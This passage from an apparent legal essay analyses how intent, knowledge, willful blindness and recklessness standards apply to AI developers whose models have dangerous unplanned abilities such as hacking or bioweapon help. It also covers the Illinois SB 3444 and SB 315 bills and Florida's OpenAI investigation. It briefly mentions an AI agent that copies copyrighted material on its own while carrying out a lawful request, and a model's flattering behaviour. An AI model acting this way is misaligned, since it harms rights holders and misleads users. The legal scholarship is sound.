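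Another court may have left more room for claims based on knowledge. A photographer sent Twitter more than 100 takedown notices and alleged that it ignored them all. The court allowed the case to continue and noted that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit concludes that *Cox* does not protect willful blindness to specific infringement. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's reasoning, since ignoring a notice neither induces infringement nor tailors a service to it, and an appeals court may reject it.

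### Laws about what a thing is made for

Some statutes prohibit supplying certain tools, regardless of what a user did with them. They define the tools by their purpose, as export law does with the term "specially designed". The table gives the core of three such tests.

| Law | What it prohibits supplying |
|---|---|
| US wiretap statute (1968) | A device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications, if the supplier knows or has reason to know this |
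| US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) | A tool, or part of one, whose primary purpose is to defeat copy protection, that has little other commercial use, or that the supplier markets for that purpose |
| UK offence on AI tools for child abuse images (introduced in Parliament in 2025) | A tool that someone made or adapted for creating such images |

The wiretap test depends mainly on the device. The Senate report on the statute gives the example of a radio transmitter disguised as a martini olive, which has hardly any use except eavesdropping. An ordinary microphone can also pick up secrets, but most people buy one for other reasons. Software can meet the test too. In 2014 the man who sold StealthGenie, an app that secretly monitored other people's phones, pleaded guilty under the statute. A general model that can write spyware is much more like the microphone. If a company packaged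 the same model as an agent for reading a spouse's messages, the package could meet the test, even if the company never planned the underlying skill. Interception need not be the supplier's purpose, because "reason to know" is enough.

The ban on tools for defeating copy protection also covers a "part" of a product, which matters for software with many functions. In 2004 a federal court in California stopped 321 Studios from selling a program for copying DVDs. The company pointed to lawful uses, such as making backups, but one portion of the program existed solely to get past the discs' encryption. A language model is harder to divide because its skill at breaking copy protection is spread across parameters that also serve its other skills, so there may be no part that a court could single out. A court could single out an add-on, such as a script or a small file of extra parameters trained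 for the job.

Lawyers disagree about whether *Cox* affects this statute. Banner Witcoff's *The Supreme Court Clarifies Intent Is the Touchstone for Contributory Copyright Liability* reports a dispute between Yout, an online service, and the Recording Industry Association of America. Yout told an appeals court that the *Cox* test for tailored services bears on the ban. The association replied that *Cox* concerns rules made by judges, while the ban comes from Congress. The association seems to have the better argument, since the statute already has its own tests.

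The British offence does not require abuse imagery to be a tool's main use, so it might cover a tool adapted for that use even if the tool has other functions. But the words "made or adapted" appear to require more than the ability to produce such imagery. In 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to more than a thousand confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had used to train image generators. A model trained on it might produce such images even if nobody made it for that purpose. The offence would probably not cover its developer, but it would clearly cover someone who trained the published model further on abuse images.

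### When no human intended the harm

In all of these cases a human user does something wrong, but an AI agent may break the law while carrying out a lawful request. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent sets up other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user wanted only a report, and nobody can sue the software.

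In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that rules based on intent can give companies immunity because today's programs do not have intentions as people do. If liability requires intent, a company that replaces a person with a program may escape liability that it would have faced for the person's conduct. They therefore want objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. A developer would have to choose training material carefully, test thoroughly, filter harmful output and respond to new problems, and it could not defend itself by showing that it never intended an ability.

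Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law considers people's mental states. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors in a threats case to prove that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening the messages were. Without that requirement, people might keep quiet for fear of a mistaken prosecution. A program has no liberty to protect and feels no such fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend the same protection to it. This argument is persuasive for the program's own acts but less so for developers, who can be scared out of publishing something useful. Ayres and Balkin answer that negligence is flexible enough to avoid discouraging useful innovation. In a shorter version for an Oxford law blog, they also propose something like a safe harbour for copyright, which would give a fair use defence to a company that had taken sufficient steps to reduce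 infringement.

The best reply is that courts have never needed direct access to anyone's mind. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, cite *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct looked serious. Courts likewise infer criminal intent from circumstances and attribute intent to corporations. Gervais and Nay conclude that a court could treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and hold the people behind it responsible, without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

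Mukherjee and Chang turn this idea into a method for weighing evidence. A court would examine how far the system pursues goals, as a stand-in for intent, and how well it predicts consequences, as a stand-in for foresight. The system's safeguards would indicate how much care its makers took. The court would then map the links between developers, users and software to divide the blame. *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes instead to place legal duties on AI agents, without giving them rights, and to require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders.

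The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of scholars who deny that AI systems can have intentions, but Ayres and Balkin also want the law to presume that programs intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. This presumption is broader than the Restatement passage they cite for it, which requires the actor to know that the consequence is at least substantially certain.

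Attribution works well for contracts and compensation, where the aim is to decide who pays, but badly for crimes. When a court attributes an employee's intent to a company, at least one person had that intent. If it attributed an agent's apparent goal to a developer who neither wanted nor expected it, the developer would be guilty without fault, even if the court called it intent. Observable features are more useful as evidence of the developer's own aims. For example, a record of thousands of training exercises that rewarded working attacks would undermine any claim that the model's hacking skill was an accident.

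### What an intent standard still catches

An intent standard seems to leave almost all unplanned capabilities outside the law. If intent means purpose and the relevant act is training, this is true by definition, because a capability that the developer aimed at is not unplanned. Intent can also cover results that the developer is practically certain will follow, but this wider meaning adds less than one might hope. A company with a hundred million users may be practically certain that somebody will misuse its model, but a car maker is equally certain that somebody will die in one of its cars. To avoid treating this kind of certainty as intent, the Restatement (Third) of Torts advises courts to limit the rule to harm to a particular victim, or to a small group of potential victims in one area.

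Intent can also form after training. Suppose the company advertises its model's hacking skill to people who want to get into their former partners' accounts. It has now encouraged a crime, and it does not matter that the skill surprised it. If it offers discounts and technical help to a group that the police have identified as extortionists, it resembles the defendant in Direct Sales. If it trains the model further to make the attacks more reliable, the improvement is a planned capability. If it sells an add-on that only installs ransomware, a court can judge the add-on separately from the model.

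All these cases require the company to do more than supply the model. An intent standard does not cover a company that discovers the skill, says nothing about it and keeps selling to everyone on the same terms.

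## Knowledge and willful blindness

A company that keeps selling its model to everyone after discovering the model's hacking skill knows what it is selling, even though crime is not its purpose. A statute against *knowingly* supplying such a model would cover the company. Its natural defence is that it did not know, and the strength of that defence depends on what a court counts as knowledge.

Suppose a model can break into a corporate network without human help. Its developer has *actual knowledge* of this if the developer's testers watched the model do it. The developer has *awareness of a high probability* if nobody has run that test but staff have seen enough of the model's other work to think it would almost certainly succeed. The developer has *constructive knowledge* if nobody suspected anything but a properly run company would have found out.

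Section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code counts awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. This fits ordinary speech, in which people say they know things they are not quite certain of. Constructive knowledge is different because it concerns what the developer ought to have known, which makes it a form of negligence about a fact. Courts accept it only where a statute or a rule of civil law allows it, as the wiretap statute does with the words "reason to know". As Mukherjee and Chang point out, product law treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed.

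### Knowing what a dangerous object can do

The leading American case on how much an owner must know about a dangerous object is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staples v. United States* (1994). Police and federal agents searching Staples's home found an AR-15, a civilian rifle that normally fires one shot per trigger pull. Someone had filed away a metal stop that prevents automatic fire and installed parts from the M-16, the military version of the rifle. When agents tested the gun, it fired more than once per pull, which legally made it a machine gun. Possessing an unregistered machine gun carried up to ten years in prison. Staples testified that the rifle had never fired automatically for him and worked badly even as an ordinary rifle. The trial judge told the jury it was enough that he knew he had a dangerous device of a type likely to be regulated, and the jury convicted him.

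The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. The statute did not mention a mental state, but judges presume that defendants must know the facts that make their conduct a crime, so the government had to prove that Staples knew the rifle could fire automatically. The government had relied on an exception for unusually dangerous goods, such as narcotics and hand grenades, which people handle at their own risk of breaking the rules. The Court refused to extend the exception to guns in general. About half of American homes contained a gun, so owning one was not enough to make people expect strict regulation. The long prison term also counted against applying the exception.

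Suppose Congress made it a felony to release, without a licence, any model that can carry out a complete network attack on its own, but specified no mental state. Under *Staples*, a prosecutor would probably have to prove that the developer knew its model had that ability. Proof that the developer knew it was releasing a large general-purpose model, and knew such models can be dangerous, would not be enough.

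The prosecutor would reply that the most advanced models are more like grenades than rifles. This argument is weak against a start-up that adapts a small model for customer service, but stronger against a leading developer. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, developers' published policies set thresholds for abilities such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A company that has written down which abilities would make its product dangerous can hardly claim that it had no warning. But a court would look at the whole class of products, which most people use for harmless tasks such as writing emails, and with a long prison sentence at stake it would probably follow *Staples*. Congress could settle the matter by specifying the required mental state in the statute.

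The U.S. Supreme Court expected prosecutors to have little trouble proving that a defendant knew a gun was a machine gun, because the gun may show outward signs of what it is and anyone who fires it finds out at once. But a customer can use an AI model for correspondence for a year without seeing any sign that it can hack, and even its developer may learn of the skill only by testing for it. The best evidence of knowledge will therefore usually be the developer's test records, and a developer that never ran the tests will have no such records.

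### From a drug courier to a deep fryer

Courts were dealing with willful blindness long before modern AI. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a stranger in a Tijuana bar offered Jewell and a friend $100 to drive a car across the border. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right", but Jewell accepted. He told an agent that he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car, so he had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk. He found nothing and assumed that the border officers wouldn't either. He had noticed a space behind the trunk but had not looked into it, and it held 110 pounds of marijuana.

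The judge told the jury that it could convict Jewell even if he did not actually know about the drugs, as long as his ignorance resulted entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. Nine of the thirteen appeal judges upheld the conviction. They thought deliberate ignorance was as blameworthy as knowledge, and expected drug couriers to take advantage of any rule that excused it.

Judge Anthony Kennedy, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the instruction did not require Jewell to have been aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs. He gave the example of a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package, and who is innocent even if he decides to take it home without looking inside. Kennedy also wanted the judge to tell the jury to acquit if Jewell had actually believed the car was clean. He wrote that true ignorance, however unreasonable,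 cannot support a conviction for a crime that requires knowledge. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, now contains both safeguards and states that carelessness or foolishness is not enough.

The Supreme Court defined willful blindness in a patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him it was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and concluded that the fryer did not infringe.

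Eight justices found this sufficient to hold Pentalpha liable for inducing its American customers to infringe the patent, a form of liability that requires knowledge of the infringement. They held that a willfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference to a known risk", which required neither, since a known risk may be small and an indifferent person need not do anything to stay ignorant. Willful blindness therefore requires more than recklessness.

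Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, was the only dissenter. He thought the doctrine unnecessary, because a jury can often infer actual knowledge from a defendant's efforts to avoid evidence. He also doubted that blindness is always as bad as knowledge, and gave the example of a defence lawyer who avoids finding out whether a client is lying. Blame may depend on the reason for not looking, and an AI developer could have a good reason, since measuring how much a model could help with a biological weapon may require training it to be better at that. The majority's two conditions do not mention motive, but the majority did consider it as evidence. It could not think of any reason for keeping the company's lawyer uninformed except to be able to deny knowledge later.

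### Is declining to test willful blindness?

A prosecutor who wanted to treat an untested model as a known danger could argue as follows:

1. On the day of release, the model had the dangerous ability.
2. The people who decided on the release believed that this was highly probable.
3. They could have run a test that would probably have settled the question.
4. They took deliberate steps to avoid finding out.
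5. The law treats people who do this as knowing the fact.

The developer therefore knowingly released a model with that ability.

The legal rule in the final premise is well established in American federal courts. Investigators can often prove afterwards that a model had the ability, if the developer has kept the old version and they can test it. The ability also fits the doctrine, because section 2.02(7) covers existing facts and not the future results of a person's conduct, and whether a model has an ability is an existing fact once training ends. A customer's later use of that ability is a future event, so a developer does not "know" of misuse under the Code merely because it thinks misuse highly probable. US export regulations define knowledge more broadly, to include awareness that something will probably happen.

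The requirement about belief is the hardest to prove. The developer must have believed there was a high probability that this particular model had this particular ability. Leading companies accept that future models may become dangerous, but a possibility is much less than a high probability. The Supreme Court gave no percentage, though it quoted an English scholar's view that one must almost be able to say that the defendant actually knew. Internal forecasts, the previous model's scores and worried messages between staff could all be evidence of the developer's belief. A developer that sincerely but foolishly believed its model was harmless is not willfully blind, so the rule may tempt companies to learn less about their models.

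#### A cancelled test

Suppose a developer plans twenty attempts at a simulated 32-step attack. In the first five, the model gets as far as step 28, and the lead tester writes that it will very likely finish in one of the remaining fifteen. A manager reads this, cancels the rest, and tells the team to stop discussing the matter in writing. These facts clearly support both of the Supreme Court's conditions for willful blindness.

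If the model had completed the attack even once, the developer would have had actual knowledge, and the prosecutor would not need to prove willful blindness. A developer may also have innocent reasons for cancelling a test. The simulated network may have been faulty, or the team may have moved to a harder test of the same skill, which would mean it was examining that skill more closely.

#### A test that nobody planned

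A small firm that adapts someone else's model for customer service and has never thought about hacking may be negligent, but it is not willfully blind, because it has no belief that the model can hack. A leading developer may well have the necessary belief if its last model was already good at hacking and its own forecasts show the next one doing better. The prosecutor must still show that someone decided against testing, perhaps with the minutes of a meeting at which an engineer proposed a test and the others rejected it. Published policies could also be evidence. METR found that developers commit in these policies to testing whether models are approaching capability thresholds, and dropping a promised test is much more like cancelling a planned test than never having thought of one.

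#### A weak test

A deliberately weak test is the closest parallel to the deep fryer case. Pentalpha commissioned a patent search but did not tell the lawyer that it had copied SEB's fryer, the fact he most needed. A developer would be doing much the same if it recorded a low score after giving the model a single attempt, no tools and its normal safeguards, knowing that these conditions would hide the ability.

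Most weak tests have more ordinary causes, such as a tight schedule or an outdated method. Comparing a weak test with the developer's other tests can help identify the cause. If the team that advertises the model's coding skill allows it a hundred attempts and specially built tools, while the team checking for hacking allows one attempt and no tools, the company should explain the difference. Outsiders seldom have enough information to make such comparisons. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) surveyed companies' safety reports and found that they rarely gave results both with and without safeguards. Staff who honestly trusted a weak test believed that the ability was absent, so the Code's exception for actual belief protects them.

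### Whether saving money is a deliberate step

Developers can reasonably object that *Global-Tech* requires action, and a company that doesn't pay for a test has not acted. Every developer leaves countless possible tests unrun, and if each omission counted as a deliberate step, the second condition would add nothing to the first. The Supreme Court criticised the lower court for not requiring "active efforts" to avoid knowledge.

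The argument that inaction can count as willful blindness starts from the cases the Supreme Court cited in support of its own test. In one, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit had described ignorance as deliberate when a person had notice that crime was particularly likely and "intentionally failed to investigate". Jewell did nothing more than leave the compartment alone. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, the jury decides whether the defendant "deliberately avoided learning the truth", and a person can do that by doing nothing. On this view, the defendant must have chosen not to look in order to avoid knowing, so a company that only wanted to save money does not qualify.

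The price of the test is then evidence of the reason for skipping it. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a way to measure how easily a company could have established a fact. Each procedure available to the company gets a score:

score = (1 − *ε*) / (1 + *T*/*τ*)

Here *T* is the amount of resources, such as time, that the procedure is expected to use, *τ* is a reference time suited to the context, and *ε* is the chance of error. The company's score for the fact is the highest score among its procedures. If *τ* is one week and the error rate is 10%, a test that takes one day scores 0.79 and a laboratory study that takes ten weeks scores 0.08. Perrier suggests that avoiding a fast query that uses few resources could support a finding of willful blindness.

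The score is useful evidence of motive, since a company that spent heavily on training cannot plausibly claim that it skipped a one-day test to save money. But Perrier also proposes that a company should count as knowing a fact once the score passes a threshold. That would include facts no one at the company had ever thought about. This is constructive knowledge, and it could not satisfy the requirement that the defendant believed the fact to be highly probable.

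Courts have not yet decided whether refusing to test a model can be a deliberate step to avoid knowledge. A company's argument that it was not should succeed if the company had many tests to choose from and no particular reason to run the one in question. The argument is much weaker if staff already suspected an ability and had identified a specific test for it, and someone with authority refused to run it without a believable reason.

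### When a company knows

So far "the developer" has been treated as one mind, but a large developer has thousands of employees, and they know different things.

Suppose an evaluator gets a model to complete a simulated attack on Friday and leaves the report in a drafts folder. On Monday, a product team that hasn't heard about it releases the model. In American federal law, a company generally knows whatever an employee learns within the scope of the job, so the company knew on Friday. The rule is harsh, but without it managers could protect the company by keeping bad news from reaching them. English courts have traditionally attributed to a company only the mental states of the people who direct it, an approach that Perrier calls the identification doctrine. Under that approach, the company would know about the evaluator's finding only once it reached someone senior enough, which gives executives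 a reason to avoid test results.

An ambiguous score is harder to classify. If a model answers 60% of a set of hacking questions correctly, the company knows that it will do about as well on similar questions, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out. The company does not know whether the model can break into a real network, where better tools may help it or unfamiliar obstacles may stop it. The company knows of the ability only if the people who saw the score concluded that the model probably had it, so their messages from that week may matter more than the score. A company that decided in advance what score it would treat as dangerous will struggle to call that score ambiguous afterwards.

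An automated alert may record a risk without any person forming a belief about it. For example, a monitoring program might record that a customer's agent has got into a hospital's network, but nobody reads the entry. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer cannot claim ignorance of risks identified in its own system's logs. Perrier relies on the theory of extended cognition, which treats notebooks, phones and databases as parts of the mind that uses them. On this view, a company's records may belong to its knowledge if staff can retrieve them quickly and reliably. That condition is hard to meet when an alert is buried among thousands of false ones. An unread alert is better evidence of constructive than of actual knowledge. The case for willful blindness is much stronger if a manager switches the alerts off after several have proved accurate.

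### Adding up what employees know

The three developers' problems become harder when no single employee has all the relevant information. The First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the best-known authority for combining what different employees know. American banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Between May 1983 and July 1984 a customer, James McDonough, made 31 withdrawals above that amount, each time by handing a single teller two to four cheques for less than $10,000 apiece. The bank reported none of them until it received a grand jury subpoena in 1985.

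The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew part of the reporting rule, another knew a second part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this would convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The appeals court upheld the instruction as "not only proper but necessary", because corporations divide up knowledge and should not be able to escape responsibility by doing so.

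That crime also required willfulness, which the trial judge treated separately. The jury could find willfulness if an employee had willfully failed to file a report, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. Collective knowledge alone was therefore not enough for a conviction. The jury may not have needed collective knowledge, since a former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". But the same jury acquitted the head teller, so its reasoning is uncertain.

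Critics share the bank's worry. They argue that combining what several innocent employees knew does not make any of them guilty, and that a company that failed to connect their information has usually been careless, which is a lesser fault than knowing. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. threw out a False Claims Act verdict against Science Applications International Corporation, a government contractor, because the trial judge had let the jury combine employees' knowledge in this way. The court thought this imposed liability for a loose kind of constructive knowledge, which the Act did not allow.

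Combining knowledge works even less well for a model's abilities. Knowing every part of a reporting rule comes close to knowing the rule. But suppose one engineer knows that a model can find flaws in software, another that it can write code to exploit them, and a third that it can move between computers on a network. The model may still be unable to do all three in sequence without losing its way, and somebody would have to test whether it can. The company knows of each ability, and if any one person has put them together, it may also be aware of a high probability that the model can combine them. Otherwise, a prosecutor who adds up what the engineers know is asking the court to credit the company with an inference that nobody drew.

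## Recklessness: ignoring a risk one is aware of

A developer that thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its model can shut down a hospital's network does not know that the model can do this. It is not willfully blind either, because one in five is well short of a high probability. Releasing the model anyway may be reckless. Under the Model Penal Code, the release is reckless if the developer consciously disregards the risk, the risk is substantial and unjustified, and the release is a gross departure from acceptable conduct.

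*Consciously* means that the person thought of the risk. They need not have quantified it, but someone who never thought of it is at most negligent.

A risk can be *substantial* even if its probability is well below 50%. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Kagan wrote that the risk need not "come anywhere close to a likelihood". A driver who speeds through a crowded area will probably hit nobody but may still be reckless. The size of the possible harm matters too. A 1% chance that a model will help someone kill thousands of people may be substantial, even though a 1% chance that it will help someone cheat in an exam is not.

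Whether a risk is *unjustified* depends on what the person hoped to gain and whether they could have gained it more safely. A surgeon may attempt an operation that kills four patients in ten if the patient would otherwise die. When Moonshot argued that its open model helps defenders as well as attackers, it was in effect arguing that the risk was justified. That argument is weaker if a company could have gotten most of the benefit from a limited release, such as Anthropic's with Mythos Preview.

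The *gross departure* requirement excludes ordinary lapses. A leading developer that ran no biological-weapons tests when all its competitors did would likely meet the requirement, while one that ran the usual tests but misread an ambiguous score probably would not.

Suppose a developer releases a model without testing whether it can help make a biological weapon, and the model turns out to be able to. The developer's mental state depends on what its managers were thinking.

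| What the managers believed | Why they ran no test | Likely mental state about the ability |
|---|---|---|
| The model almost certainly has the ability | They wanted to be able to deny knowing | Willful blindness |
| There is a fair chance that it does | They wanted to launch on time | Recklessness |
| Nothing, because the question never came up | Nobody thought of it | Negligence, if a reasonable developer would have |

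Managers who skip a test to launch on time would probably not be liable under a knowledge standard. Under a recklessness standard, their reason for skipping it matters only in deciding whether the risk was justified, and meeting a launch date is a poor justification for a grave risk.

Civil courts often use a looser definition. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), the Supreme Court said that civil law generally treats people as reckless if they knew of the risk or if it was so obvious that they should have known. Under that definition, a developer can be reckless about a danger it never considered.

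### Awareness of one model or of its whole kind

A developer may accept that general models tend to become good at hacking but claim it did not know that its own model had. A skiing case helps show the limits of that defence. In 1997 Nathan Hall, a trained ski racer who worked as a lift operator at Vail, Colorado, skied down a slope at high speed, hit another skier and killed him. Lower courts threw out a charge of reckless manslaughter, reasoning that skiing like that would probably not kill anyone. In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court sent the case to trial. It held that a jury could infer from Hall's training and experience that he was aware of the danger, even if he had not seen the man he was about to hit.

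The same reasoning applies to general knowledge about models. Recklessness concerns a risk, and a person who knows that most models of a certain size and training can hack has good reason to think that the next one might. The prosecutor still has to show that someone drew that conclusion. Hall's jury eventually convicted him of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser crime, so it was apparently not persuaded that he had recognized the risk.

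The awareness also has to be reasonably specific. A chief executive's speech about the dangers of AI is weak evidence of recklessness about one product, because it shows only general awareness. Developers' published safety frameworks are better evidence, because they name particular abilities and the thresholds at which each becomes dangerous. A system card is better still, because it gives test results for one model. At an Illinois hearing in April 2026, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, testified that at least three leading developers had disclosed that their models may give novices meaningful help with biological weapons (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). A developer that has published such a finding about one model will struggle to claim that it was unaware of the same risk in its next model.

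These documents also solve a problem that troubled courts in cases about corporate knowledge. Senior people normally approve what a company publishes about its risks, so a prosecutor need not establish awareness by combining what different engineers remember.

Proving recklessness requires showing that the developer disregarded the risk, as well as that it was aware of it. A system card that reports a dangerous ability will usually describe the safeguards the developer added in response, and a developer that took reasonable steps against a risk has not disregarded it. A developer is most exposed when it didn't follow its own written policy, for instance if it launched a model without the extra protections its framework required above a certain score.

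### Illinois and the liability shield

Victims who sue over a dangerous product do not normally need to prove recklessness. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have required them to do so for the largest AI disasters. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026, and Cutinello describes it as an initiative of OpenAI.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill, covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. The developer of such a model would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not intentionally or recklessly cause, if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on the model's assessments. A harm is critical if at least 100 people die or are seriously injured, or property damage reaches $1 billion, and the model caused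 or materially enabled the harm. The harm must also result either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model itself doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

These thresholds produce odd results. If a developer's carelessness helped a poisoner kill 99 people and injure nobody else, the developer would face ordinary negligence claims, but if the poisoner killed 100, the shield would apply. A billion-dollar attack in which a human hacker directed a model would also fall outside the definition, because the model would not have acted alone.

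According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI gave two main reasons for its support. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team testified that inconsistent state rules "could create friction without meaningfully improving safety", and a spokesperson said the approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Consistency is a fair argument for uniform reporting rules, but it does not justify letting a developer whose carelessness contributed to a hundred deaths owe the families nothing.

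Critics focused on that point. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, quotes Anthropic's objection that the bill was a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar very low, because the law typically disregards the defendant's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil of Touro University thought that publishing a few documents was too little to require in return for near-total protection. Even the sponsor, Cunningham, wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief, PPC Land reports.

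Anthropic backed a rival bill, Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 3261, which would have required large developers to publish and follow a public safety and child protection plan and to report serious incidents. The bill did not shield developers from liability for catastrophes, and Munis reports that it would have made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

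Neither bill became law. In May, Niedermeyer told the Senate that OpenAI did not support the safe harbour in SB 3444 and that some people had mistaken its silence on the provision for endorsement (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*, citing the newsletter Transformer). SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22 without a floor vote (Illinois General Assembly, 2026, *SB3444*). By then, Edly-Allen had moved her support to SB 315, a negotiated bill on catastrophic risk that both companies endorsed (Moore, 2026, *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*).

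Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6. It requires safety frameworks, incident reports and annual outside audits, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Only the attorney general can enforce it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. So victims in Illinois still have to rely on ordinary tort law, where they usually need to prove only negligence.

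### A weak test and a mass-casualty attack

Suppose SB 3444 had passed. A developer publishes a protocol that commits it to test whether each model can help with biological weapons. Before one release, its testers ask each question once, give the model no tools and leave its refusals switched on. The developer publishes the resulting low score. Months later, a small group uses the model to make and spread a pathogen that kills 140 people, and the victims' families sue.

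To prove ordinary negligence, the families would have to show that a reasonable developer would have tested better and that better testing would probably have prevented the attack. The developer would invoke the shield in response. The bill does not assign the burden of proof, but a defendant who relies on a statutory exemption normally has to show that it applies, so the developer would probably have to prove that it published the documents and followed its protocol.

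Weak tests might not prevent that, because the bill requires a "high-level summary" of testing procedures but sets no minimum quality for them. If the developer committed only to "testing" in its protocol, one attempt per question would comply. If it committed to a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability, it broke its own rules and would lose the shield, even if its staff were honest. The developer would therefore have been safer publishing a vague protocol.

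It is harder to tell who must prove recklessness. The bill shields a developer from liability only if it was not reckless, which suggests that the developer must prove it was not. PPC Land instead reads the bill as requiring proof of intentional or reckless conduct before a developer is liable. The difference could decide the case if the company kept few records, since whoever has the burden of proof loses when there is no evidence.

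The bill also leaves "recklessly" undefined. Illinois's criminal code requires conscious disregard of a risk. Under that definition, the developer would very likely have been reckless if a tester warned that the score was meaningless and managers launched anyway. If everyone trusted the score, the developer would not have been reckless, and the families would recover nothing from it even if they proved it careless. They could instead cite *Schneiderman v. Interstate Transit Lines* (1946), in which the Illinois Supreme Court's account of reckless disregard included failing, "through recklessness or carelessness", to discover a danger that ordinary care would have revealed. If a court adopted that reading, the bill would give developers little protection from liability.

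The publication requirements would not apply if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer surprised by a new capability could rely on this exception, but because of the word "reasonably," the families could argue that a competent developer would have expected the difference.

### Homicide charges against companies

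Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless killing is manslaughter and a killing through criminal negligence is negligent homicide. Companies can commit both. In 1978 three teenage girls died in Indiana when a van hit their Ford Pinto from behind and the car caught fire. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide. Because the statute was so new, they could not rely on the car's original design and had to prove that Ford had recklessly failed to warn owners or repair the cars in the few weeks before the crash. The jury acquitted Ford. In 2020 the utility Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started a wildfire, and was fined about $3.5 million, a trivial sum for such a company.

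The Ford charge is the closer parallel to a developer that learns of an ability after release and keeps selling. But the Pinto was dangerous without anyone misusing it. When a stranger commits a deliberate crime with a model, the developer can argue that the stranger alone caused the deaths. That argument can fail. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted both parents of a school shooter of involuntary manslaughter. The parents had given their son access to a gun and ignored clear warnings about him, but a developer seldom knows that much about one user.

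Florida is investigating whether OpenAI ignored a risk it was aware of. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest and how many victims it takes to attract media attention, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). A year after the shooting, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) cites the state's rule that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it. OpenAI denied responsibility for the shooting (Fortune, 2026).

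The investigation has little to do with unplanned capabilities, since telling someone when a campus is busy is ordinary work for a chatbot. The subpoena requested policies on users' threats and on cooperating with the police, along with lists of staff and managers, but not capability tests. The legal theory is also demanding, because an accomplice in Florida must intend the crime to happen. Manslaughter by culpable negligence would require less. Florida courts describe culpable negligence as a reckless disregard for human life, and it can cover a defendant who should have known that the conduct was likely to kill.

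Uthmeier seems to be looking for awareness as well as intent. "How aware were they of the behaviors of the crimes that took place?" he asked about OpenAI's executives in September, WLRN reports. Florida's separate civil suit quotes an April 2025 OpenAI statement about the flattering behaviour of its GPT-4o model, according to PPC Land. OpenAI published it twelve days after the shooting, so it is weak evidence of what the company knew beforehand. The criminal investigation was still open in September, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*.

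### Arguments over new offences

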